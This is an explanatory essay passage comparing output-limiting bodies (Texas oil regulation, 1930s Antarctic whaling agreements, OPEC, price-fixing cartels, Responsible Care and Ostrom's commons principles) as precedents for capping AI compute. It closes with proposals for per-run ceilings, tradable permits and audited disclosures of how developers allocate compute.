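Defeat in court explains little by itself. The Texas commission lost far more often than the raisin committee, and under weaker laws. It recovered because most producers, facing ruinously low prices, decided they needed the limits and then persuaded the legislature. The raisin growers lost one case, about one method of limiting sales, and had legal alternatives. But by then they had fewer vines and little surplus, so hardly anyone wanted a replacement.

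A power kept for emergencies may not be usable when one arrives. The Texas limits lapsed because demand caught up with capacity, and producers didn't need them for decades. In that time the commission lost much of its ability to reimpose them, though the law still allowed it. Few people in the industry had ever worked under limits, and nobody was sure how to write a new order. Texas also mattered less in a world market, as Sitton's conditions show.

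Quebec's system has had several advantages at once, so it is hard to say which saved it. The province dominates its market, its courts sided with QMSP, and demand has grown enough that most disputes are about who gets more quota. The system has not recently had to impose deep cuts on producers who had just borrowed to expand. That could change once the 7 million new taps are running, if demand stops growing and the surplus is more than the reserve can hold.

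## Can a limit hold across national borders?

When oil produced above the Texas limit crossed the state line, Texas could eventually turn to Congress. Producers in different countries have no such authority above them, but they can sign contracts with each other, and each government can control its own companies. Norway and Britain tried both in whaling in the 1930s.

### Whalers leave the harbour

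By 1914 about two-thirds of the world's whaling, which supplied oil for soap and margarine, took place around the Falkland Islands Dependencies, British territories near the Antarctic. According to Holt's *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, whalers needed a sheltered harbour there to process their catch. Britain could therefore limit the number of whaling stations and the number of catchers (the boats that chase and harpoon whales) at each one.

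In the mid-1920s Norwegian companies built factory ships with stern ramps, so crews could haul whales aboard in the open sea, where they needed no British licence. The Antarctic catch rose from 12,625 whales in 1926–27 to 40,201 in 1930–31, and oil production rose from 0.9 million to 3.6 million barrels, according to *Le Nord* (1938), a Nordic review.

Buyers could not absorb so much whale oil. In the spring of 1931 the price fell from £25 a ton to £10 within a few months. The Norwegian fleet stayed at home the next season, and only 7 expeditions went to the Antarctic, down from 47 the year before (Norwegian Committee for Whaling Statistics, *International Whaling Statistics XVI*, 1942).

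### The agreement of 1932

In June 1932 most of the whaling companies agreed on a limit for the coming season. A Falkland Islands government file, *Restriction of whaling operations in the Antarctic during the season 1932-33* (1932), has the full text. Each company's quota was the average of its 1930–31 output and its capacity, less 38 percent. This compromise between the past-output rule and the capacity rule gave a total of 1,931,734 barrels. Three Norwegian-led groups held half of it.

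Each company also had a quota of whales, set at one blue whale for every 110 barrels. Two fin whales, three humpbacks or five sei whales counted as one blue whale. A company that got more than 110 barrels from each blue whale could keep up to 10 percent more oil, so it had a reason to use the whole carcass. In 1932–33 the Antarctic fleet averaged 101 barrels per whale, up from 90 two seasons earlier, though a different mix of species may explain part of the rise.

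A committee of five supervised the agreement. Members elected four of them, with one vote for every 5,000 barrels of quota, and the three non-Norwegian companies chose the fifth. If a company produced too much, the committee could share the excess oil among all the members. Three arbitrators settled disputes, and the governor of Vestfold, a Norwegian whaling district, chose the presiding arbitrator.

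The companies also tried to keep their equipment away from outsiders. A member could not sell or rent out a factory ship or catcher for whaling unless the new user accepted the limit. Each member gave the committee a guarantee of £1.50 per ton of its quota, about 12 percent of the oil's price that season, and would forfeit it if it sold the ships it had been allotted. Contracts like this could work without an international court because the members had money and ships within reach of Norwegian or British law.

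### Unilever on both sides of the market

Members could not sell ships to buyers of whale oil at all. The companies probably had in mind Unilever, the soap and margarine maker that dominated the market. Unilever already owned a whaling company with two factory ships, and that company stayed outside the first agreement. Holt writes that Unilever broke away only from the second, but a British diplomat in Oslo reported in June 1932 that its subsidiary had not joined the first.

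Unilever's two ships produced about 360,000 barrels in 1932–33, or 15 percent of the Antarctic total. Unilever also bought the whole season's output at about £13 a ton, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Whale Oil Industry* (1932). The members produced roughly 350,000 tons, so every extra £1 a ton would have cost Unilever about £350,000. Unilever therefore had more to gain from a low price, unlike an ordinary outsider, which benefits if the members' limit raises the price. The price recovered only slightly from its low of £10, though the Depression must have been partly responsible.

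### From contracts to treaties

The companies renewed the agreement for 1933–34 with almost the same total but could not agree on quotas for 1934–35. Norway shortened the season by law instead, and most foreign companies followed voluntarily.

Twenty-one companies signed a new agreement for 1935–36 and eight did not. It would take effect only if the Norwegian government imposed quotas on the Norwegian companies that had stayed out, which it did. Members also paid the owners of four factory ships £145,000 to keep the ships idle, and agreed to a fine of £100,000 for anyone who built a new one. But Norway had no power over a Japanese company that had begun whaling in the Antarctic without restrictions.

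Members increasingly agreed to restrain themselves only if others did too. Salvesen, a Scottish company, accepted a smaller quota on condition that a South African rival kept to the official season. In August 1936 British companies offered to limit themselves to 900,000 barrels if the Norwegians would accept 1,409,000, according to the Otago Daily Times' *The Whaling Industry* (1936). The British and Norwegian governments settled mainly for a three-month season and a limit on catchers per expedition. One German and two Japanese expeditions ignored these rules.

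In June 1937 nine governments, including Germany's but not Japan's, signed a whaling treaty. It set a season and minimum lengths for whales, but it did not limit the total catch or the number of catcher boats. In the first season under the treaty, the Antarctic fleets killed 46,039 whales, more than ever before. Four Japanese expeditions hunted without restriction, and a South African one started a month early. Norwegian companies then tried and failed to negotiate a cut in the number of catcher boats.

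Norway and Britain took 89 percent of the world's whale catch in 1932–33 but only 64 percent in 1937–38, while the combined share of Germany and Japan rose from 4 percent to almost 25 percent. A low price would not necessarily have driven the newcomers out, because a country that wants the oil itself may keep hunting at a price that would ruin a private company. Germany's position at the 1938 whaling talks, according to a U.S. State Department account, was that without colonies it had no other access to animal fats.

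### Did the limits protect whales?

Antarctic oil production stayed about a third below its 1930–31 peak for four seasons. Holt credits the first two agreements with a reduction of this size, but the peak is a poor basis for comparison because the price had since collapsed and most of the fleet had already stopped for a year without any agreement. In 1934–35, when the companies had no quotas, they produced 2.45 million barrels, almost the same as in 1932–33. This doesn't prove the quotas were useless, since the shorter season may have limited output in their place that year. The quotas may also have kept the fleet from returning straight to overproduction in 1932.

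The Committee for Whaling Statistics attributes the restrictions partly to the economic crisis and partly to a wish to preserve the whales. Holt thinks the companies mainly wanted a better price. The calculation of the limit supports Holt, because the companies based it on past output and the capacity of the ships, without estimating how many whales the stock could lose. But they had reason to worry about the stock, since in 1929 an international scientific council had called the industry's growth "a real menace to the maintenance of the stocks of whales".

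The Antarctic catch also changed in ways that a limit on oil could not prevent. The figures below come from *The International Whaling Situation*, a 1938 article in *Le Nord*, and from the Committee for Whaling Statistics.

| | 1932–33 | 1936–37 |
|---|---|---|
| Barrels of oil | 2,456,462 | 2,658,108 |
| Whales killed | 24,327 | 34,579 |
| Blue whales | 18,891 | 14,304 |
| Fin whales | 5,168 | 14,381 |
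| Immature share of blue whales killed | 8% | 34% |
| Average length of blue whales killed | 84.0 feet | 77.5 feet |
| Barrels of oil per catcher | 20,817 | 13,562 |

The fleets killed 42 percent more whales to get 8 percent more oil. Blue whales were becoming scarcer and smaller, so crews killed more fin whales to make up the difference. Counting two fin whales as one blue whale made sense for measuring oil, but it let companies keep killing blue whales as long as they could find them. Protecting the whales would have required a separate limit for each species.

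### OPEC, a cartel of governments

The members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) are governments, so they can order their own oil producers to cut output. Prosecutors also treat sovereign states much more cautiously than companies. OPEC has lasted 66 years, while the recent private international cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied lasted an average of seven and a half years.

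OPEC ministers negotiate the quotas at regular meetings, which in recent years have included Russia and other exporters in the wider group OPEC+. They have to judge how much each country could produce, and every country gains from a high estimate of its own capacity. For 2027 they had an independent review of capacity. On 29 November 2026 they postponed the decision on targets because they disagreed about the review's estimates, according to Al-Monitor's *Iraq leans toward OPEC suspension after capacity review dispute* (2026).

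OPEC cannot fine members for exceeding their quotas, and they have often done so. Saudi Arabia, its largest producer, has sometimes made up for this by cutting its own output further, and its main threat is to stop doing that. In the early 1980s it cut production by roughly three-quarters while others pumped too much. In late 1985 it gave up and began raising output to win back sales, and by the middle of 1986 the price of oil had fallen by more than half. It raised output again in the spring of 2020 after Russia refused to cut further. About five weeks later the two countries agreed on very large cuts, although the pandemic had given both a strong reason to agree anyway.

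This kind of punishment costs the punisher most. If the price falls by $10 a barrel, a country that sells 10 million barrels a day loses $100 million a day, while one that sells 1 million loses $10 million. Saudi Arabia can afford such losses for a while because its oil is cheap to produce, but a smaller member may reasonably doubt that it will accept them to punish a minor breach.

### Why members leave

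On 28 April 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that it would leave OPEC on 1 May. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that the UAE had about 14 percent of OPEC's capacity (Drilling Contractor, *UAE announces withdrawal from OPEC*, 2026). The country had long complained about its quota (Domonoske, *The United Arab Emirates is quitting OPEC oil cartel*, 2026). It planned to raise its capacity from about 3.4 million barrels a day to 5 million by 2027 (Gulf News, *5 reasons why UAE’s exit from OPEC, OPEC+ is big*, 2026). Almost a third of that larger capacity would have stood idle if the UAE had still produced only 3.4 million barrels a day. One of its ministers said that the decision to leave reflected the country's "true production capability" (Rigzone, *UAE Withdraws from OPEC, OPEC+*).

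The UAE left OPEC with three days' notice and had no deposit to lose. It can now expand while the remaining members hold back. Saudi Arabia could respond by flooding the market, but Wood Mackenzie notes that the UAE can balance its budget at a much lower oil price than its neighbours, so it could withstand a price war better than most. The timing also helped, because the war with Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz and OPEC's output had fallen by 27 percent in March. While Gulf producers could not ship their oil, quotas hardly mattered and extra Saudi production was no threat.

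Countries have left OPEC for different reasons. Qatar, which left in 2019, said it wanted to concentrate on natural gas. Angola left at the start of 2024 after rejecting its quota. Iraq, one of OPEC's founders, was leaning towards suspending its membership at the end of November 2026 because of the dispute over capacity. Oil & Gas 360's *Venezuela weighs OPEC exit as producer group faces growing fragmentation* (2026) reported in August that Venezuela was also considering leaving.

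### When a cut raises revenue

Each departure makes further cuts less attractive to the members that remain. Let *m* be the group's share of the market. Suppose that when the price rises by 1 percent, buyers purchase *e* percent less and outsiders produce *s* percent more. The group's sales then fall by *e* + (1 − *m*) × *s*, measured as a percentage of the whole market. Dividing by *m* gives the fall as a percentage of the group's own sales. As with the canned peaches, a small cut pays only if this fall is smaller than the percentage rise in price, so the condition is

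*e* + (1 − *m*) × *s* < *m*.

The table shows how strongly outsiders can respond before a cut stops paying, if *e* is 0.2.

| Group's share of the market | Cutting output raises revenue if *s* is below |
|---|---|
| 85% | 4.3 |
| 60% | 1.0 |
| 35% | 0.23 |
| 30% | 0.14 |
| 20% | Never |

If a group with 35 percent of the market loses a member that produces as large a share of its output as the UAE did of OPEC's, the group's market share falls to about 30 percent. The outside response needed to make a cut unprofitable is then only about three-fifths as strong as before. The whaling companies that signed in 1932 produced 85 percent of Antarctic whale oil. Margarine makers could also use vegetable oils, so *e* was probably well above 0.2 and the companies less secure than their market share suggests.

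Both responses also grow over time. Buyers find substitutes, and outsiders drill wells or build ships, so a cut that makes money in its first year may lose money by its fifth.

### When the aim is to prevent harm

Producers who want to prevent harm care about how much total output falls, even if they lose revenue. When the group cuts its output by one unit, the price rises until buyers give up part of that unit and outsiders replace the rest. Outsiders replace this fraction of the cut:

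(1 − *m*) × *s* / (*e* + (1 − *m*) × *s*).

Suppose a group has 60 percent of the market, the elasticity of demand (*e*) is 0.1 and the elasticity of outsiders' supply (*s*) is 0.9. Cutting output raises the group's revenue but prevents little harm, because outsiders replace 78 percent of the cut. If *e* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.25, outsiders replace only 14 percent, so the cut prevents far more harm, but the group's revenue falls. Slow expansion by outsiders helps a group with either goal, but buyers who keep buying as prices rise help it raise revenue and make it harder to prevent harm.

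The fraction can understate the problem when everyone draws on the same resource. When members spared whales, outsiders could find whales more easily and catch more, even if the price stayed the same. An outsider's output may also do more harm than the output it replaces, as when Japanese ships hunted outside the agreed season. Governments may also expand an industry for strategic reasons regardless of the price, as Germany did with whaling and as China might do with AI if only American developers accepted a compute cap.

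## How long do such bodies last, and what predicts survival?

The cases so far differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which features determined how long each body lasted. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing many cartels, voluntary industry programmes, and communities that share a fishery, forest or irrigation system.

### How long cartels last

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) compares nine samples of cartels, mostly from the 20th century. The average lifetime in these samples ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. About half of the cartels ended within five years, but some lasted for decades. Japanese export cartels, which were legal and had the government's active support, lasted longest on average.

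Some of this variation comes from how researchers count. The shortest average covers 28 cartels that ended before the Second World War. Adding 43 others that the war cut short raises the average to 8.3 years. Many cartels also break down and start again, and members may disagree about whether that makes one cartel or two. When makers of organic peroxides quarrelled around 1992, two of them thought one cartel had ended and another had begun, while a third thought the same cartel was going through a bad spell.

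*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7 and a range of 1 to 29.

| What ended the cartel | Number of cartels | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation that followed from another case | 13 | 8.8 |
| Customer complaint | 7 | 4.0 |
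| Other official action, including tips from whistleblowers | 29 | 8.2 |
| A member's request for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Growth of outsiders | 7 | 6.4 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Secret cartels mostly enter such samples when someone catches them, which distorts the averages. Suppose 100 cartels would collapse after one year and another 100 would last ten years, and authorities catch 10 percent of active cartels each year. They would catch 10 of the short-lived cartels and about 65 of the long-lived ones. The long-lived cartels would make up 87 percent of the sample but only half of all cartels.

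Levenstein and Suslow accept that their average may be too high for this reason, but other errors lower it. Getting caught cuts a cartel's life short, and authorities often suspect that a cartel began earlier than they can prove. In the example, 35 durable cartels would also be missing from the sample.

The average duration of the cartels that are caught can rise when enforcement improves. In a model by Harrington and Chang that Levenstein and Suslow discuss, tougher enforcement makes the least stable cartels collapse immediately, so the ones left to catch are older. Consistent with this, cartels caught after 1998 had lasted longer than those caught between 1995 and 1998.

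### Why members confess

Authorities played a part in about four-fifths of the breakups, but sometimes a member had alerted them. Since 1993 the US Department of Justice has automatically spared the first member to confess from criminal penalties if the department has not already begun an investigation. The European Commission introduced a similar policy in 1996.

Members tend to confess when a cartel no longer earns them much. Rhône-Poulenc, a chemical company already in trouble over a vitamins cartel, confessed to one in methionine but kept quiet about another in methylglucamine. The methionine cartel had little effect on prices by then, because Monsanto had refused to join and was growing, whereas the two members of the methylglucamine cartel controlled the entire world market. Shell reported a wax cartel in March 2005, a month after its members had failed to agree on prices.

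Levenstein and Suslow count a cartel as having collapsed from within if it ended because of cheating, competition from outsiders or a request for amnesty. Their 81 cartels existed for a combined 654 years. Authorities ended 49 of them and the other 32 collapsed from within. In an average year, a cartel therefore had about a 7.5 percent chance of being ended by the authorities and about a 5 percent chance of collapsing from within.

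### What raises or lowers the risk

Levenstein and Suslow then estimated how various features changed each risk. A ratio of 2 means a feature doubles the yearly risk, and a ratio of 0.5 means the feature halves it. A dash means they reported no estimate.

| Feature | Risk from authorities | Risk of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed scheme to compensate members who sell too little | – | 0.14 |
| Active help from a trade association | 2.52 | 0.22 |
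| Retaliation against members who cheated | 0.39 | 4.11 |
| Separate regions or customers for each member | 0.23 | No clear effect |
| A member that cannot cover its interest payments | – | 3.41 |
| Years after 1995 | 4.36 | 4.17 |

A third of the cartels had compensation schemes. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a producer that was well over its quota at the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. Such a rule removes much of the gain from overselling, and nobody has to prove that the producer meant to cheat. If a compensation scheme multiplied the yearly risk of collapse by 0.14, a 5 percent risk would fall to 0.7 percent, and the chance of getting through ten years without a collapse would rise from 60 to 93 percent. Some of this effect may come from trust, because members who already trust each other find it easier to agree on such a scheme.

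Punishment seems to do the opposite. Nearly every cartel relied on the threat of retaliation, but only 19 percent carried it out, and those were about four times as likely to collapse. This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which a good threat works without being carried out. Levenstein and Suslow also found that retaliation often reflected a deeper dispute over the terms. For example, when one maker of insulated pipes refused terms proposed by the market leader, ABB, prices in major markets fell by 20 percent. Punishment may therefore be more a symptom of an unstable cartel than a cause of its collapse.

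Another weakness in the data is that Levenstein and Suslow recorded a cartel as using compensation or punishment if it did so at any time in its life. A long-lived cartel had more chances to do either, which could exaggerate the benefit of compensation. The same bias would make cartels that punished look more durable, but they still collapsed more often, so the finding about punishment is probably more reliable than the one about compensation.

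About 80 percent of the cartels exchanged figures to monitor each other, but monitoring had no significant effect on the risk of collapse. This is weak evidence that monitoring doesn't help, because few cartels without it were left for comparison, and those may have been in markets where members could see what rivals were doing anyway.

A trade association helps a cartel settle disputes, but it also leaves records that authorities can use against the cartel. Suppose a cartel without an association faces the average yearly risks of 7.5 percent from authorities and 5 percent from collapse. With an association, the risk from authorities would rise to about 19 percent and the risk of collapse would fall to about 1 percent, so the total would rise from 12.5 to about 20 percent a year. If the cartel were legal, only the lower risk of collapse would matter.

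Economists have often expected large buyers to break cartels by tempting members with big orders. Levenstein and Suslow found no clear effect of concentrated buyers, but only about 6 percent of their sample sold to concentrated industries, so the test was very unlikely to detect one. Large buyers can also gain from a cartel. In the Netherlands, bitumen suppliers agreed with a group of large road builders to give them bigger rebates than smaller builders received.

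The number of members and the industry's concentration had no clear effect either. About a third of the cartels tried to shut out rivals, for example by buying them or refusing to license technology. Levenstein and Suslow describe these cartels as somewhat less likely to break up, but the ratios they estimate are above 2, which would mean a higher risk of breakup.

The large rise in both risks after 1995 fits the change in enforcement, but the method probably exaggerates the increase. The sample includes only cartels that were active after 1990, so it leaves out any that ended in the 1970s or 1980s, which makes the earlier years look safer than they were.

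Impatience also matters, as the earlier arithmetic predicts. Having a member in financial distress more than tripled the risk of collapse, while market interest rates had no clear effect. But *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015), which studied more than 500 cartels that the Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, found that they were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high.

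### Responsible Care

Some industry bodies set standards of conduct instead of limiting output. They face the same free-rider problem, since a firm can benefit from the industry's better reputation without helping to improve it. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public lost confidence in chemical companies in general. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care.

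The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it let each firm choose its own targets. Members assessed themselves every year, and nobody had to check their reports. When King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had never expelled a firm for failing to follow it.

King and Lenox used official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business. Membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large and well known, and they polluted more than comparable firms.

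The industry's emissions fell by nearly half, but members improved more slowly than non-members. Members also improved no faster after the programme began than before, while other firms began to improve faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led critics to pay more attention to non-members.

The evidence suggests that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' progress on toxic emissions, but it is too weak to conclude that the programme slowed them down. The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, though that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, and the study did not cover worker safety or preparation for accidents.

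In *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, Michael Lenox used ten years of data on the chemical industry to test two explanations for why members stayed. Firms might take part for a benefit that only participants receive, or to sustain a programme that helps everyone. The data fitted the second explanation.

Taking part can make sense for a large firm even if others contribute nothing. Suppose a firm's participation costs it 10 and benefits the whole industry by 100. A firm that receives 15 percent of that benefit gains 5 by taking part, while one that receives 5 percent loses 5. If enough large firms take part for this reason, the programme can survive many free riders. But a programme that protects the industry's reputation may survive without reducing pollution.

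A cartel's long life is poor evidence that its output limit worked. Levenstein and Suslow mention agreements that existed on paper for years with little effect on prices.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that apparently did improve safety at American reactors. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, its members faced less competition, and it could call on the government regulator. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King later listed what effective programmes tend to have in common in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business. Campaign groups or the threat of regulation put pressure on members, third parties often check compliance, and members have a forum for changing the rules.

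### Ostrom's principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had long managed shared resources without the ruin that Hardin predicted. In 1990 she proposed eight principles that their institutions seemed to share. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested these principles against 91 later studies, with detailed accounts of 77 cases. They split three of the principles in two. The table shows how often each resulting principle was present in cases of successful and failed management, leaving out cases with too little information.

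| Principle | Meaning | Present in successes | Present in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear users | People know who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1b. Clear resource | People know where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2a. Local fit | Limits on use suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2b. Fair shares | Users who contribute more receive more | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
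| 3. Participation | Most people under the rules can help change them | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| 4a. Monitoring | Someone checks the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4b. Accountable monitors | Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
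| 7. Right to organise | Governments do not challenge users' right to make rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Nested bodies | Small groups work within larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every condition was more common in successes than in failures, though the evidence for nested bodies was weaker than for the rest. Cox and colleagues also rated how strongly each of the 91 studies supported the principles on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, so much of the criticism came from arguments rather than evidence.

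Researchers probably study successful communities more than failed ones, which makes the principles look more reliable than they are. Of the 39 cases with clearly defined users, 31 succeeded, or 79 percent. If researchers were five times as likely to write about a success as about a failure, the true rate would be about 44 percent. Communities without clearly defined users would still succeed much less often, provided that researchers favoured successes equally in both groups. A more serious problem is that the same author often judged both whether a community succeeded and whether it followed a principle, and someone who has already decided that a community succeeded may look harder for good rules.

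Cause and effect can also be reversed, as they may be with punishment in cartels. In one Indian study that Cox and colleagues cite, forests with guards were in worse condition than those without. The study concluded that villagers hired guards because their forests were already in trouble.

It is uncertain whether the principles apply to larger groups. Cox and colleagues did not test any large systems, though they think fair shares, participation and ways to settle disputes would probably still help. Some critics argue that the principles leave out what holds a community together, such as trust or the knowledge that each member can hurt the others. Communities also tend to manage a resource less well when they depend on it less.

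The villages and the chemical industry seem to need different monitors. In two Nepalese forests, guards hired and supervised by the users did better than guards paid by the local authorities. King and Lenox suggest that an industry may need well-informed outsiders to check its members and impose sanctions. Both views can be right, because villagers lose their own firewood if a guard is lax, while much of the harm from a chemical plant falls on people outside the industry.

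## What would a compute cap limit, and how would it be measured?

Anyone monitoring an AI developer needs a quantity to measure. A model's capabilities can't be weighed like a fishing cooperative's catch, so most proposals for pacing AI development measure the compute that goes into the model. The choice of unit matters, as the whaling companies' limit on barrels of oil showed.

### Operations in one training run

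The simplest compute cap is a ceiling on the arithmetic in a single training run. An operation is one addition or multiplication, and a run uses roughly

number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds.

Suppose a developer has a million chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in training. Together they would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under three days, and 10²⁴ in about 42 minutes.

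The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, used this kind of limit in a draft international agreement on superintelligence in November 2025. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

A ceiling on each run does not limit the total compute a developer uses in a year. The developer in the example could do more than 120 runs of 10²⁶ operations a year, or spend the time on experiments that improve the next run. It could also let a finished model reason for longer before it answers, which takes compute but no training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers around the world assumed that models gained ability from ever larger pretraining, just as developers were turning to longer reasoning instead. Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage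 of training.

Better algorithms weaken the ceiling further. Assuming the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, the ceiling must halve every year too, or it will permit more capable models each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then fit under the draft's limit of 10²⁴ in less than seven years. The draft would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms.

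A compute cap set too high may restrict very little. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, these included models that advanced the frontier. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would not have prevented Anthropic from training them.

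### Permits that developers can trade

A governing body could instead fix the total compute that all developers may use for training or research, issue permits for it, and let developers trade them. The total would stay the same however many chips developers installed. A developer that wanted to slow down could sell its permits, so it would be paid for holding back, as the owners of four factory ships were in 1935. The body would still have to decide whether to allocate the first permits by past use, capacity, or some other rule.

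Trading works well for pollock because the stock loses the same number of fish whoever catches them. Compute is different if most of the danger comes from the most capable model. Suppose four developers each hold permits for 10²⁶ operations. If one buys the other three developers' permits, the total stays the same, but that developer can carry out a single run four times as large. A permit scheme would probably need a ceiling on each run as well.

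Permits also don't limit improvements in algorithms. If better algorithms double what each operation can achieve, developers can do twice as much with the same permits, and the body has to cancel half of them to keep the cap as strict as before. Developers that had recently paid for permits would have good reason to oppose this.

### The share that goes to capabilities research

Larsen and Dean's plan of November 2026 would limit the share of each company's compute that goes to capabilities research. Companies would first publish a verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), a regular, independently audited report of how they divide their compute. They would then move compute from capabilities research to other uses until they were under the cap. Larsen and Dean both work with the AI Futures Project, a research group whose members also wrote several of the other proposals discussed below.

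Under the plan, each company would start by logging every job that runs on its chips, measured in chip-hours. The entry for a research job would list its owner, when it ran, and the chip type, code and data it used. It would also link to any AI agents the job started, or to the agent that started the job. The entry for a job that runs a finished model would list the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the output is later used in training. It would include the text itself unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep it.

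AI and human reviewers then classify the compute. Larsen and Dean count it as capabilities research if it makes models any more capable. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to help with any of these. They admit that the boundary is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases.

Their broad definition makes it harder to relabel capabilities research as safety work, but it also puts some safety research under the cap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make the model both safer and more useful, so research on that method would have to compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same 15 percent.

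The company also has to convert different chips into a common unit, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Suppose a company has 800,000 old chips and 200,000 new ones, and each new chip does the work of three old ones. If it puts 150,000 of the new chips on capabilities research, that research uses 15 percent of its chips but 32 percent of its compute.

The table shows an invented disclosure for one company before and after it reallocates its compute. The percentages add up to slightly less than 100, presumably because of rounding.

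| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Some of the compute that serves customers also helps improve models, because the company trains on the results. In the first column, this is 2 percent of all compute, which brings the total for capabilities to 66 percent. In the second column, the total is 20 percent, so the company would have to cut further to meet a 15 percent cap.

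The invented 64 percent looks plausible given the little we know about real spending. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and only 27 percent of that went to serving paying customers, according to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) in the Hungarian business paper Világgazdaság. The other 73 percent also paid for free users, among other things, so the share for capabilities research must have been below 73 percent.

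### Disclosure and audit

Larsen and Dean suggest that companies publish a disclosure every two weeks. It would give the overall split of the company's compute, the method used to calculate it, the ratios used to compare chips, an estimated error rate, and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects the company had classified as something other than capabilities research, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

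If a company has misclassified 10 percent of this compute, even a sample of 30 projects has about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one misclassified project. At 1 percent, the chance is 26 percent for a single disclosure but above 99.9 percent over a year of fortnightly disclosures. These figures depend on each sample being new and on readers recognising a misclassified project from its description, which they may not do in edge cases.

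An independent auditor would verify each disclosure. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the auditor must check that the compute it can see is being used as the company reports, and that the company has no hidden compute. Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI development needs both checks, even a limit that never mentions compute. For example, a rule that developers need approval before a training run does little if nobody knows what all their chips are doing.

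Companies would at first publish the figures under SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Larsen and Dean want companies to switch as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully to protect themselves, although this wouldn't help if the executives were lying or didn't know what their staff were doing.

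Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a binding cap would give companies much more reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error at about 6 percent even under that pressure. How far a company could exceed the cap depends on what the 6 percent is measured against. Suppose a company with a million chips may use 150,000 of them for capabilities research, and reports using exactly that many. If the error is 6 percent of all its compute, the true number could be as high as 210,000, which is 40 percent over the cap. If it is 6 percent of the reported figure, the true number is at most 159,000.

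Checking compliance between rival countries would be harder, because neither would give the other's inspectors the access that a company can give its auditor. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for such checks aren't ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

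*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an earlier proposal from the same research group, would avoid part of the classification problem. It suggested minimum shares instead of a maximum, for example 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. Auditors would check that the company had published the code and results of its safety research, with limited exceptions. They would not have to judge whether the research was really about safety, because a company has little reason to spend compute on advances it must give to its rivals.

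These minimums would leave 5 percent for everything else, a much tighter limit than Larsen and Dean's. The company in the table had 7 percent of its compute idle, so unless the shares counted only chips in use, it would break the rule even if it did no capabilities research.

### A million chips

A cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research does not fix the amount. If a company has a million chips and uses 640,000 of them for capabilities research, a 15 percent cap allows 150,000, so 490,000 chips have to move to other work. If we also assume, for illustration, that the company's fleet doubles every year, the same cap allows 300,000 chips a year later.

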